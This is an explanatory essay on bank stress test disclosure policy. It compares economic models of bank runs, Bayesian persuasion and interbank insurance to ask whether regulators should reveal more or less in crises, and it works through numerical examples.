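# Whether bank stress tests should reveal more or less in a crisis than in calm times

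## What a stress test reveals and what changes in a crisis

A bank stress test is a regulator's estimate of how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe downturn and how much capital it would have left. Capital here means the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. American regulators ran a large public test in 2009, during the global financial crisis, and regulators in many countries have since made such tests a routine part of supervision.

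Economists disagree about how much a stress test should reveal in a crisis. Some argue that if the regulator stays silent, creditors will suspect every bank, so it should publish which banks are strong and which are weak. Others argue that naming weak banks during a crisis causes them to fail and may damage the rest. Both arguments depend on how banks fund themselves.

### How a sound bank can fail

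A bank makes loans that run for years and funds them largely with money that its creditors can withdraw at short notice. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, illustrates the consequences with a small example based on his 1983 model with Philip Dybvig. A hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank lends out the $100, and each dollar lent returns $2 at the end but only $1 if the bank calls the loan in early. Depositors do not yet know when they will need their money, so the bank offers them a kind of insurance by promising $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and $1.813 to anyone who waits.

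If 25 people need their money early, the bank calls in $32 of loans to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, which gives the 75 who waited $1.813 each. Everyone gets what the bank promised. But suppose a depositor who doesn't need cash expects 57 or more of the 100 to withdraw. The bank would have to call in so many loans that waiting would pay less than $1.28, so her best move is to withdraw too. Seventy-nine withdrawals would take $101.12, and the bank has only $100. This is a run, in which many creditors withdraw at once because each expects the others to. The run destroys the bank even though no loan has gone bad and the bank was solvent, in the sense that its loans, held to the end, would have covered its debts.

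Since both outcomes are self-fulfilling, something has to move depositors from one to the other. Diamond suggests that it is news that nearly everyone sees and knows others see. A newspaper story about a bank's poor performance can start a run even among readers who know the story is wrong, if they expect other readers to act on it. A published stress test is news of this kind, and it can calm creditors as well as frighten them.

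Governments introduced deposit insurance to stop runs by ordinary savers. Large banks also borrow from investment funds, companies and other banks, often without insurance and for days or weeks at a time. These lenders can run on a bank by declining to renew their loans, a danger economists call rollover risk.

A bank that loses its funding must sell assets. If many banks sell similar assets at once, they push prices below what the assets would otherwise fetch. Such a fire sale also hurts banks that are not selling, because it lowers the market price of the assets they hold. The sale can also suffer from adverse selection. Suppose half of the loan portfolios on offer are worth 100 and half are worth 60, and buyers cannot tell which is which. Buyers bid 80. Owners of the good portfolios who do not need cash immediately keep them off the market, and the bid drops to 60. A sound bank that urgently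 needs cash then has to sell a portfolio worth 100 for 60.

Goldstein and Sapra (2013) similarly write in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* that, during the panic of the financial crisis, the market could not tell solvent banks from insolvent ones. A credible test supplies that information. Whether this helps depends on how many banks turn out to be weak and what happens to them next.

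### The steps of a stress test

The Federal Reserve (2026), the central bank of the United States, published its latest annual test in June 2026. The test assumed a severe recession in which unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, and house prices fall by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by 58 percent. The Federal Reserve then fed data from 32 banks into its own models and projected each bank's income and losses over nine quarters.

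The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) projects that the banks would together earn $719 billion after running costs. They would set aside $635 billion for bad loans and lose about $83 billion on trading, securities and other positions, leaving $1.2 billion before tax. Loss rates range from 1.5 percent on ordinary mortgages to 17.1 percent on credit cards, so a bank's result depends heavily on the types of loans it makes.

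The regulator uses a bank's income and losses to calculate its remaining capital. The main measure is the ratio of the bank's common equity to its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The lowest point the ratio reaches is the figure that matters. For the 32 banks together, the ratio fell from 12.8 to 11.2 percent and then recovered to 12.7, against a required minimum of 4.5. Results varied widely among banks. First Citizens' ratio dropped from 11.2 to 6.7 percent, while that of Charles Schwab, whose loans lose little in this scenario, stayed above its starting level throughout.

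The result of a stress test has different consequences in a crisis than in calm times. According to Schuermann's *Stress Testing in Wartime and in Peacetime* (2016), a crisis test is meant to get capital into the banks, while a calm-time test helps decide whether to let them pay it out as dividends or share buybacks. In a crisis, the regulator tells a bank with a shortfall to raise new capital from private investors or, failing that, from the state. In calm times, the result feeds into the bank's ordinary capital requirement. For large American banks, that requirement combines the 4.5 percent minimum, a "stress capital buffer" of at least 2.5 percent and a surcharge for the most systemically important firms, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. The 2026 test did not change the buffers, because the Federal Reserve had already voted to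 hold them steady until 2027.

In the last step, the Federal Reserve publishes capital ratios, revenues and loss rates for every bank by name. These figures are about capital, and Schuermann points out that banks typically run short of cash long before they run short of capital. A bank with a good result could therefore still suffer the run in Diamond's example. A good result makes such a run less likely only to the extent that it changes what creditors believe about the bank and about one another.

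### Informativeness, disclosure and leniency

A regulator who "reveals less" may be doing any of several things. The test may sort banks less finely, which makes it less informative. The regulator may learn a great deal but publish little of it, which reduces disclosure. Or the test may be easy to pass, which makes it lenient. Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, in *Handbook of Financial Stress Testing*, report six basic choices in designing a test, with the standard for passing listed separately from the decision about what to publish.

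Informativeness and leniency are the easiest to confuse. Take ten banks, six strong and four weak, and three possible tests:

| Test | Banks that pass | Banks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6 strong | 4 weak |
| Strict | 4 strong | 4 weak and 2 strong |
| Lenient | 6 strong and 2 weak | 2 weak |

The strict and lenient tests are both less informative than the exact one, because anyone with the exact results could reproduce either test's results by relabelling two banks, but nobody could recover the exact results from either test. The strict test fails some strong banks, so a pass proves that a bank is strong, but a failing bank still has a one in three chance of being strong. The lenient test passes some weak banks, so a fail proves that a bank is weak, and a passing bank has a three in four chance of being strong. In both cases the regulator is pooling, which means giving some strong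 and some weak banks the same result so that outsiders treat them alike.

In the model of Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz (2023), the best single test is strict enough to fail all the weak banks and some of the strong ones, because including strong banks among the failures reduces the stigma of failing. This may help a regulator who tells every failing bank to raise capital, since investors are then less inclined to treat the order as proof of weakness.

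The regulator also decides how much to disclose. It could run the exact test and announce only that four of the ten banks need capital, without naming them. American law requires the Federal Reserve to publish results but lets it decide how much detail to give, according to the business school Chicago Booth. Full disclosure does not guarantee a demanding test. Schuermann cites the European test of 2011, for which the authorities released spreadsheets of data on 90 banks but projected a need for new capital that was too small to be credible.

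Goldstein and Sapra, who on balance favour disclosure, list four ways in which detailed results can do harm:

- Banks insure one another against bad luck by lending among themselves, and this arrangement can break down once everyone knows in advance who will need the help.
- Managers may take short-sighted decisions in order to pass.
- Creditors may give the public result too much weight against their own information, and run.
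- Traders have less reason to investigate banks for themselves, so market prices tell the regulator less.

They place most of the benefits of disclosure at the system level and most of the drawbacks at the bank level.

A regulator must also decide whether to publish the models behind a test, not only the results. Leitner and Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, show that banks can game a model they know, but may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing if the model is secret. The regulator can remove that fear by making the test easier instead of revealing the model. The Federal Reserve moved towards openness on September 30, 2026, when its board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes capital requirements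 steadier, and it also halves the first-year effect of a sudden change in a bank's result.

A stress test's leniency is hard to observe because no single number measures it. *Big banks all pass the Fed's less vigorous stress tests* (Sweet, 2025) describes the American test of 2025, which all 22 banks passed, as notably less vigorous than those of earlier years. The scenario for 2026 had a smaller fall in national output than the one for 2025 (4.6 percent against 7.8) but larger falls in share prices and commercial property. Banks' capital held up better than in recent tests, partly because their recent income had grown and the Federal Reserve's models carry stronger income forward into the imagined recession.

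Strictness can also vary with the economy by design. Under the American rule that Schuermann described in 2016, unemployment in the scenario must rise by at least four points and peak at 10 percent or more. It must therefore rise by at least five points if it starts at 5 percent, but only by at least four if it starts at 8 percent, so the hypothetical shock is larger in good times. This is a simple state-dependent policy, meaning one that changes with economic conditions, and it applies to the severity of the scenario, not to how much the regulator publishes.

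### Persuading investors who know how the test works

A regulator can gain from a test that mislabels some banks even if investors know exactly how it does so. The reasoning comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which models a sender who chooses a test before anyone knows the outcome. The receiver sees both the test's design and its result, and the sender cannot hide or alter the result. The receiver updates her beliefs correctly, so she is not deceived, and her updated beliefs across all possible results, weighted by their probability, must average to her initial beliefs.

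The sender can gain from an inexact test because the receiver's beliefs change gradually while her decisions change all at once. An investor either lends to a bank or doesn't, and once she is confident enough to lend, further reassurance has no effect. Suppose investors think so poorly of banks in general that they would lend to none without a test. An exact test wins funding for the strong banks, but it leaves investors more confident in those banks than they need to be in order to lend. The regulator can therefore let some weak banks pass too, until investors are only just willing to lend to a bank that passes. More banks then get funding than under an exact test, and the banks that fail are all weak. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that when the receiver does what the sender least wants, she is certain that she is right to do it.

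If investors would lend to every bank without a test, the same regulator gains nothing by running one, because the results could only make some banks lose their funding. Whether to test, and how detailed the results should be, therefore depends on what investors would do without any results.

Stress testing fits this framework well. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (2022) restates a model by Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner in which a bank and its regulator know the quality of the bank's asset but the market does not. The market bids for the asset after seeing the test result, and the regulator designs the test to make a run as unlikely as possible. Regulators may have other aims, which can call for different tests. In an example from *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024), the authority wants investors to match their investments to the health of the banks, without driving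 them into speculation that pays off when banks are in trouble. All such models also assume commitment, meaning that the regulator keeps to its announced rule even when tempted to break it.

### Three meanings of a crisis

Economic models represent a crisis in at least three ways, and they do not all point in the same direction.

In some models of a crisis, the average bank is weaker than in good times, and investors who used to lend without information about individual banks now refuse unless they learn something reassuring. A regulator who was right to disclose nothing in good times now has a reason to disclose results that distinguish at least some banks from the rest, to persuade investors to lend to them.

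In some crises, banks' losses become more closely linked because the banks hold similar assets and would have to sell them at the same time, though the average bank may be no worse off. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2018), in *Design of Macro-prudential Stress Tests*, study tests that reveal how far banks' portfolios overlap, combined with capital requirements that cushion against fire sales. In their model, the regulator sets requirements using full information when the risk to the whole system is low. When that risk is high, the regulator pools the banks, so the test does not fully distinguish between them.

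New capital may also become scarce in a crisis. Finding a weak bank is useful if someone will then recapitalise it, but dangerous otherwise. Schuermann considers a fiscal backstop, a government promise of money to support the banks, a necessary part of a crisis test, because without one supervisors may hesitate to choose a harsh scenario. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge, whose chapter Farmer and colleagues summarise, goes further, arguing that testing in a crisis is viable only if regulators have the tools to deal with any problems it reveals.

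A model in which average quality falls can therefore imply that regulators should disclose more in a crisis, while a model in which losses become linked can imply that they should disclose less, and neither need be wrong. Part of the dispute is about which of these changes is the main one in a crisis. Real crises tend to bring all of them together, so a regulator during one has to judge which is doing the most damage before applying any model's rule.

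## Models that favour more disclosure in bad times to prevent a general run

When the average bank weakens and investors cannot tell strong banks from weak ones, they may withdraw from all of them. Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2012) model this danger in *Transparency in the Financial System* and conclude that a regulator should say nothing about individual banks in good times and publish each bank's results in bad times.

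### The model

Investors put money into banks, and each bank invests it in a long-term project. Strong banks earn a net return of μ + Δη and weak banks earn μ − Δη, where μ is common to all banks. Before the projects finish, investors learn p, the share of banks that are strong. This tells them how healthy the banking system is, but not which banks are strong. They then either stay in their bank or withdraw what they put in.

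Withdrawals hurt the investors who stay, because the bank has to break up its project to pay those who leave. If a share l of a bank's investors withdraws, the return to the rest falls by c times l, so c measures the cost of early liquidation.

Suppose μ = 0.05, Δη = 0.04 and c = 0.12. If everyone stays, a strong bank earns 9 percent and a weak bank 1 percent. If almost everyone withdraws, the few who stay lose 3 percent in a strong bank and 11 percent in a weak one. Both banks are solvent but vulnerable to the kind of run Diamond described.

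The regulator has tested the banks and knows which are strong. Banks can't credibly report their own strength, because every weak bank would claim to be strong. The regulator wants the highest total return, and it chooses between revealing every bank's type and revealing none. Investors can believe what it reveals. Because they know p, the regulator could pass off a weak bank as strong only by labelling a strong bank as weak, which would save a bank earning 1 percent and lose one earning 9 percent.

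### Why investors follow a single rule

If all investors knew μ exactly, the model could not predict which banks would suffer runs, because each investor would stay if she expected the others to stay and leave if she expected them to leave. Bouvard and colleagues remove this ambiguity with global games, a technique that Morris and Shin (2000) explain at length in *Global Games*. Each investor receives her own slightly inaccurate estimate of μ. Even tiny errors leave her a little unsure of what the others believe.

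An investor who estimates a bank's return at less than zero withdraws whatever the other investors do. An investor whose estimate is just above zero expects about half of the others to have lower estimates and leave. Their withdrawals would cost her about 6 percent, far more than the return she expects, so she leaves too. Investors with slightly higher estimates expect her to leave and make the same calculation. This continues up to an investor who estimates the return at 6 percent, whose expected gain from staying just covers the loss from half of the others leaving.

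A similar chain of reasoning runs downwards. An investor who estimates the return at more than 12 percent stays even if she expects everyone else to leave. One whose estimate is just below 12 percent expects at least half of the others to stay, so she stays too, and the reasoning continues down to 6 percent. The two chains meet there, so the only outcome is that investors stay if and only if the bank's expected return is at least c/2. They therefore stay with banks known to be strong, whose expected return is 9 percent, and leave those known to be weak, whose expected return is 1 percent.

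The argument works only if investors' private estimates of μ are precise enough compared with public information. Morris and Shin show that when people share a very precise public forecast, they can all act on it, and there may again be more than one possible outcome. Bouvard and colleagues assume that the condition holds, and disclosure in their model doesn't affect it because it concerns only the bank-specific part of the return. A real stress test also publishes projections for the whole banking system, which could make investors' beliefs about μ more alike. A strong result would then protect a bank less reliably than it does in the model.

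### When silence stops working

If the regulator stays silent, every bank looks average, with an expected return of μ + (2p − 1)Δη. Investors stay in all the banks if this return is at least c/2. If it is lower, they run on all of them and take their money back, so the total net return is zero. If the regulator discloses, investors leave the weak banks and stay in the strong ones, which gives a total return of p(μ + Δη).

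As long as silence prevents a run, it beats disclosure by (1 − p)(μ − Δη), which is what the weak banks earn by surviving. The threshold is the value of p at which the average bank's expected return equals c/2:

p∗ = (c/2 − μ)/(2Δη) + 1/2

In the example, p∗ = 0.01/0.08 + 0.5 = 0.625. The regulator should disclose if fewer than 62.5 percent of banks are strong.

| Share of strong banks (p) | Expected return of an average bank | Total return under silence | Total return under disclosure |
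|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.081 |
| 0.8 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 0.625 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| 0.6 | 0.058 | 0 (run on every bank) | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0 (run on every bank) | 0.045 |

At p = 0.8, investors expect a return of 7.4 percent from an average bank and need only 6 percent to keep their money in. Strong banks can therefore be grouped with some weak ones and still keep their funding. At p = 0.5 they cannot, and without disclosure the strong banks fail along with the weak ones.

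Disclosing when silence would have been safe loses less than 0.004, while staying silent just below the threshold loses about 0.056. A regulator close to the threshold who is unsure how investors will react should therefore stay silent only if it is about 94 percent confident that they won't run. The gap between these losses would be narrower if weak banks earned more, because exposing them would then waste more.

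The threshold p∗ changes with economic conditions. If μ rises from 5 to 6 percent, p∗ falls from 0.625 to 0.5, so the regulator can stay silent through worse shocks. If c rises from 0.12 to 0.14, p∗ rises to 0.75, because each investor has more to fear from the others' withdrawals. With 70 percent of banks strong, silence is safe when c is 0.12 but causes a general run when c is 0.14, even if no bank's loans have got worse. Assets are usually harder to sell in a crisis, so c is likely to rise as p falls.

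Banks can lower the threshold themselves by holding assets that are easier to sell, which makes withdrawals less damaging, but these assets earn less. Bouvard and colleagues show that if investors cannot see how liquid an individual bank is, each bank holds too few of them, because holding more would not make investors trust it more. They take this as an argument for liquidity requirements.

### Frequent small runs or rarer general ones

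A regulator may be unable to change its policy as quickly as conditions change. Bouvard and colleagues therefore consider a regulator that must choose between permanent disclosure and permanent silence before anyone knows p, when every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under permanent disclosure, investors always run on the weak banks and never on the strong ones. Under permanent silence, they run on no banks when p is above the threshold and on every bank when it is below.

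In the example, the average return over all values of p is 0.045 if the regulator always discloses and 0.028 if it never does. Switching between the two at p∗ yields 0.046, less than 2 percent better than always disclosing. General runs are not rare in this example, since silence causes one whenever p is below 0.625.

Switching is worth more when banks are more profitable. If μ is 0.07 and nothing else changes, the state-dependent policy yields 0.061, permanent disclosure 0.055 and permanent silence 0.053. All of these averages assume that a banking system with almost no strong banks is as likely as one with almost no weak ones. If healthy systems are more common, silence does better.

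They also assume that investors always learn p. When the regulator is silent, investors who don't know p judge the system by μ alone and stay if μ is at least c/2. If μ is 0.07, permanent silence prevents every run when investors don't know p, and yields 0.07. It beats permanent disclosure unless investors learn p at least 89 percent of the time. If μ is 0.05, investors who don't know p run on every bank unless the regulator discloses. Bouvard and colleagues infer that countries where financial news spreads faster should have more transparent banking systems. If the regulator knows p and investors do not, its silence also becomes a signal about the state of the system, which tempts the regulator to stay silent for too long.

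### If some runs are useful

Every run in the model is wasteful, because even a weak bank earns something if its investors stay. If μ instead falls to 0.03, so that weak banks lose 1 percent and strong ones earn 7 percent, disclosure is better at every value of p below 1. Even when 90 percent of banks are strong, disclosure yields 0.063 and silence yields 0.062, because disclosure closes the loss-making banks. The argument for silence in good times therefore depends entirely on weak banks being worth saving. Bouvard and colleagues regard closing loss-making banks as a separate problem but accept that it adds a reason to disclose in a crisis.

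The threat of a run may also make bankers more careful. In a model by Eisenbach, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, this discipline is effective only if each bank's risks are unrelated to those of other banks. When banks' assets are correlated, banks take too much risk in good times and suffer costly fire sales in bad ones. If regulators protect weak banks by staying silent in good times, they might then weaken discipline just when it is already too weak. Silence has no such drawback in Bouvard and colleagues' model, because luck alone determines whether a bank is strong or weak.

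### Whether disclosure is what saves the strong banks

In the model, investors stay in a bank they know is strong unless c is too high. If c rose above 0.18 in the example, c/2 would exceed even the strong banks' 9 percent, and investors would run on every bank whatever the regulator published. Disclosure would therefore help in moderately bad times but fail in the worst, when banks would need guarantees, emergency loans or new capital. Bouvard and colleagues set this case aside, taking the intense debate over transparency as a sign that disclosure matters. That is weak evidence, because people also debate policies that don't work. Chaigneau himself, in Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*, advises regulators to be ready to intervene after disclosing, with a credible programme for raising private capital or government assurances to creditors.

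Disclosure also works only if banks differ from one another. If every bank held a slice of every project, each would earn 5 percent at p = 0.5, which is below the 6 percent investors require. Even a perfectly accurate test would then give every bank the same result and would not stop a run. Bouvard and colleagues find that banks would choose to specialise if they expected the regulator to follow the state-dependent policy. However, many real banks hold similar assets.

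The effect of disclosure also depends on what the test measures. Dai, Luo and Yang (2024), in *Disclosure of Bank-Specific Information and the Stability of Financial Systems*, find that disclosure moves the risk of a system-wide crisis from weak banks to strong ones. In their model, this makes a general run less likely only if the results show how exposed each bank is to system-wide risk. Publishing each bank's shortfall of funds does not help, because it does not show which banks are more exposed.

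Strong banks might also survive a general run without help from the regulator. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Most of these runs did not end in failure. Among the weakest tenth of banks, a run led to failure 59 percent of the time, while the strongest tenth rarely failed. They also identified 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. Only 11 percent of those ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

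This is hard to reconcile with a model in which a general run destroys strong and weak banks alike. If nearly all strong banks survived with their projects intact, silence at p = 0.5 would yield close to the 0.045 that disclosure yields, and the argument for disclosure would be much weaker. In the historical data, however, deposits and loans at banks that survived a run shrank by about 7 percent of the banks' earlier assets. The effect lasted more than four years, although for strong banks it was small and not statistically significant.

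But many of the strong banks survived because someone showed that they were strong. Owners put in new money, or a bank closed temporarily while examiners went through its books. Temporary closures followed 28 percent of the runs that did not end in failure. In 11 percent of all runs, newspapers mentioned that the local clearing house, an association of banks, had lent money or carried out an examination. Some of these survivals are therefore evidence that disclosure works even after a run has begun. A large modern bank would find it much harder to close while it was examined.

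Correia and colleagues also found that simple figures from published balance sheets could separate weak banks from strong ones, but depositors ran on both. They conclude that depositors were sometimes inattentive. A regulator that wants to stop a general run may therefore need to make its results easy to notice as well as accurate.

### Exposing only some of the weak banks

The regulator in the model reveals either every bank's type or none, but Bouvard and colleagues point out that it could expose only some of the weak banks. Suppose there are 100 banks, of which 50 are strong. If the regulator names 20 of the weak ones, 50 of the remaining 80 are strong, which is the 62.5 percent share that investors require. Investors stay in all 80, and the total return is 0.048, compared with 0.045 under full disclosure. This lenient test follows from Kamenica and Gentzkow's reasoning.

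The regulator still discloses more as conditions worsen. It would name 4 weak banks out of 100 at p = 0.6, 20 at p = 0.5 and 52 at p = 0.3. The unnamed banks have no margin of safety, so a little more bad news would cause a run on all of them. Naming 25 banks instead of 20 at p = 0.5 raises the expected return on an unnamed bank from 6 to 6.3 percent and lowers the total return only from 0.048 to 0.0475, which seems a small loss for the added safety. Bouvard and colleagues worry more about the discretion that partial disclosure gives the regulator. When investors cannot see p, a regulator free to choose how many weak banks to name has a reason to name too few.

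Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, let the regulator choose any public test. Investors have private information, and the regulator assumes they will respond in the way it least wants. The best test leads all investors to the same decision, but when a bank passes, an investor can't tell whether the others are staying because the bank could survive anything or because they trust one another to stay. More detail could remove that uncertainty and expose banks that depend on it. Inostroza and Pavan show that a pass-fail test is best if no announcement can make a relatively pessimistic investor more optimistic than the rest. Under that condition, a regulator that needs to reassure investors in a crisis gains nothing by publishing a bank's detailed figures along with its grade.

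A regulator can also publish the state of the banking system without naming any banks. In the *Journal of Finance* version of their model, Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2015) find that the regulator would release only this aggregate information after a moderate shock and add bank-by-bank results after a large one. Aggregate figures inform investors only if they do not already know the state of the system, and reassure them only if they believe the figures. Pereira (2021), in *Rollover risk and stress test credibility*, finds that a supervisor with little credibility cannot prevent a general run by overstating the health of the system. It has to publish results for individual banks, which causes runs on some of them.

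In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) study when to disclose information in a general model of people who do better by acting together. In their model, the best policy is to stay silent while people are confident and to release inconclusive public information if they lose confidence. The information provider never has a reason to abandon this policy later, so it works even without a commitment in advance.

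## Models that favour silence in normal times and partial disclosure in bad times

In the general-run model, silence in good times protects weak banks from their creditors. Silence can also allow banks to keep insuring one another. Economists call the loss of such insurance through disclosure the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

### How information can destroy insurance

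Suppose 100 people each own a house worth $200,000, and one of the houses will burn down this year, but nobody knows which. Each owner pays $2,000 into a fund to replace it. If someone announces in advance which house will burn, the other 99 owners have no reason to pay, and no insurer will cover that house for less than its full value. The fire does the same damage, but one person now bears all of it. If the owners had voted before the announcement, they would all have chosen not to know which house it was.

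Publishing stress test results before banks have signed binding insurance contracts destroys their chance to insure each other. The results can still do good if they help weak banks repair themselves, so the loss of insurance matters most when those banks cannot use them.

### A model with a threshold

In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) build a model in which disclosure can destroy insurance but is sometimes necessary for insurance to exist. Each bank owns an asset that will pay θ + ε. The regulator learns θ from the stress test, while ε is unpredictable and averages zero. A bank that ends up with at least 1 in cash earns an extra r. The threshold could be a debt that falls due, the minimum cost of a profitable project, or a level of cash below which creditors run.

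A bank can insure itself by selling its asset to outside investors before its luck is known. Competition makes the investors pay what the asset is worth on average, given what the regulator has published. If a bank does not know its own θ, it sells at any price of 1 or more, because the sale guarantees that it meets the threshold. At a lower price it keeps the asset, because selling would guarantee a shortfall, while with good luck keeping it might prevent one.

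Suppose half the banks are strong, with θ = 1.2, and luck can add or subtract up to 0.5, with every amount equally likely. Without insurance, a strong bank falls short of the threshold 30 percent of the time, and a weak bank falls short 60 percent of the time if its θ is 0.9 and 90 percent of the time if it is 0.6.

If weak banks are worth 0.9, the average bank is worth 1.05. When the regulator stays silent, every bank sells its assets for 1.05 and none falls short. When the regulator publishes every result, the strong banks sell theirs for 1.2, but investors offer the weak ones only 0.9. The weak banks keep their assets, and 60 percent of them fall short.

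If weak banks are worth 0.6, the average bank is worth 0.9, and silence leaves even the strong banks without insurance. Full disclosure rescues only the strong banks. Out of 100 banks, a lenient test does better by passing all 50 strong ones and a random 25 of the 50 weak ones. The passing banks are worth (50 × 1.2 + 25 × 0.6)/75 = 1 on average, so all 75 can sell for 1.

| Policy | Banks falling short if weak banks are worth 0.9 | Banks falling short if weak banks are worth 0.6 |
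|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 60% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 45% |
| Pass all strong and half the weak banks | 15% | 22.5% |

The regulator can't pass a 76th bank, because the price would drop below 1 and none of the passing banks would sell. If weak banks were worth only 0.5, it could pass 20 of them, and if strong banks also dropped to 1.1, it could pass only 10. The test therefore becomes stricter as the crisis worsens. If every bank were worth less than 1, no announcement could raise the price to 1, and the banks would need money instead.

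The argument for disclosure in bad times relies on the sudden loss at the threshold. Goldstein and Leitner point out that if banks were merely risk-averse and faced no sudden loss, the insurance market would stay open without disclosure as long as banks did not know their own θ. A sudden loss is plausible for a bank with a large debt due next week, but less so for one whose costs rise gradually as its capital shrinks.

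The regulator's silence in normal times preserves insurance only as long as nobody else can tell strong banks from weak ones. A strong bank sells for 1.05 under silence but could get 1.2 by proving its strength, which gives it an incentive to disclose. Goldstein and Leitner accept that it may be best to restrict what banks reveal about themselves. The investors in their model also never investigate banks on their own, whereas real analysts do.

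### When banks know their own strength

A strong bank that knows it is strong may refuse to sell at the average price. Suppose the extra reward r is 0.2. If the bank keeps its asset, it expects 1.2 plus a 70 percent chance of earning 0.2, or 1.34. If it sells, it gets the price plus 0.2 for certain. It therefore refuses any price below 1.14.

Even when weak banks are worth 0.9, the average of 1.05 is now too low to attract the strong banks, so the market fails through adverse selection. The regulator therefore has to disclose something even though the average bank is above the threshold. It can pass the 50 strong banks and 12 weak ones, which keeps the average just above 1.14. If weak banks are worth 0.6, it can pass only 5 of them, compared with 25 when banks did not know their own strength.

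The size of r matters because a strong bank risks losing r if it stays uninsured. If r is at least two-thirds, a strong bank will accept a price of 1, and the results are the same as when banks know nothing about themselves. A regulator considering silence would therefore need to know how much strong banks value insurance as well as how healthy the average bank is.

Goldstein and Leitner recommended no disclosure in normal times and partial disclosure in bad times in the abstracts of their 2013 working paper and its 2015 revision. They dropped that wording from the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2018, which refers instead to conditions under which full disclosure, no disclosure, a cutoff rule or a more complicated rule is best.

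The 2018 theorems still support silence in normal times and partial disclosure in bad times if banks don't know their own strength and "normal" means that the average bank is worth at least 1. Silence then achieves the best possible outcome, and only partial disclosure does when the average is lower. If banks do know their strength, silence is enough only when the average is at least the lowest price that the strongest bank will accept, which was 1.14 in the example. Disclosure would then be needed when the average is between 1 and 1.14, even though those times look normal.

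In these models, some disclosure is harmless even in normal times, because disclosure does harm only when it leaves some group of banks with an average value below the threshold. In the earlier case, where weak banks are worth 0.9 and no bank knows its own strength, the regulator could give one grade to 30 strong and 10 weak banks, worth 1.125 on average, and another to the remaining 20 strong and 40 weak banks, worth exactly 1 on average. Every bank could still sell for at least 1.

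### Why weaker banks may pass ahead of stronger ones

When the regulator cannot pass every weak bank, the natural rule of passing only those above a cutoff can waste the help that strong banks provide.

Three strong banks, each worth 1.2, have a combined surplus of 0.6 above the threshold of 1. The regulator can use this surplus to pass six banks worth 0.9, which need 0.1 each, or two banks worth 0.7, which need 0.3 each. Either way, the passing group averages exactly 1. Which choice prevents more shortfalls depends on how likely each bank is to fall short without insurance.

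Suppose luck adds 0.1 to a bank's asset 70 percent of the time, adds 0.3 another 10 percent of the time and subtracts 0.5 the remaining 20 percent. The average is still zero. A bank worth 0.9 falls short only 20 percent of the time, while one worth 0.7 falls short 90 percent of the time. Passing the six banks worth 0.9 prevents 1.2 shortfalls on average, while passing the two worth 0.7 prevents 1.8. The best test therefore passes the strong banks and the weakest ones and fails those in between.

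Goldstein and Leitner express this choice as a ratio of gain to cost:

G(θ) = Pr(ε < 1 − θ)/(1 − θ)

The numerator is the chance that an uninsured bank falls short, and the denominator is the surplus it uses up. Both are larger for weaker banks, so the ratio can rise or fall as banks get weaker. If luck follows a normal or a uniform distribution, the ratio is higher for better banks and a simple cutoff is best. The surprising result requires many small gains and a few heavy losses, much as in lending, where most loans pay a little interest and a few default.

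If banks know their own strength, the regulator may also need several passing grades, because the strongest banks will sell only at higher prices. Suppose one strong bank will sell for 1 and another only for 1.1. Grouping a bank worth 0.95 with the first uses 0.05 of surplus, and grouping it with the second uses 0.15, three times as much. For a bank worth 0.6, the amounts are 0.4 and 0.5, an increase of only a quarter. The regulator therefore saves surplus by grouping the weaker bank with the stronger partner, so the bank worth 0.6 sells for more than the bank worth 0.95. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2023), in *Persuasion and Matching*, treat this pairing of extremes as one case of a general pattern that also appears in drawing electoral districts.

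A regulator would probably struggle to defend such grades in public, and banks would exploit them. A bank worth 0.95 could make itself look worse by throwing away some of its assets. Goldstein and Leitner therefore require that stronger banks never end up worse off than weaker ones, and they forbid the regulator to assign grades at random. The best test then takes a more familiar form, in which the lowest banks fail, the middle ones share a grade and a price, and the highest sell for more.

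The ban on random grades can also increase the number of banks that fall short. In the earlier example, where all weak banks are worth 0.6, the regulator can no longer pass half of them. It must pass all or none, and passing all would close the market. Its best option is then full disclosure, under which 45 percent of banks fall short instead of 22.5 percent. If weak banks differed more from one another, the regulator could split them without a lottery, and the ban would do less harm.

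### Adding public money, and keeping the promise

Strong banks' surplus limits how many weak banks a test can pass, and a government can add to that surplus. Goldstein and Leitner give the example of a strong bank worth 1.2, a weak bank worth 0.4 and a rescue fund of 0.4. Each bank needs to raise 1 by selling shares. If the government gives all the money to the weak bank, everyone can identify it, and it still can't raise 1 because it is worth only 0.8. If the government gives each bank 0.2, they are worth 1.4 and 0.6. Investors who cannot tell them apart pay 1 for either, so both raise enough, with the strong bank still subsidising the weak one.

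Goldstein and Leitner compare this with the American rescue programme of 2008, which put capital into nine large banks of differing strength. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later told the programme's inspector general that the selection was broad to avoid stigmatising any one bank as weak.

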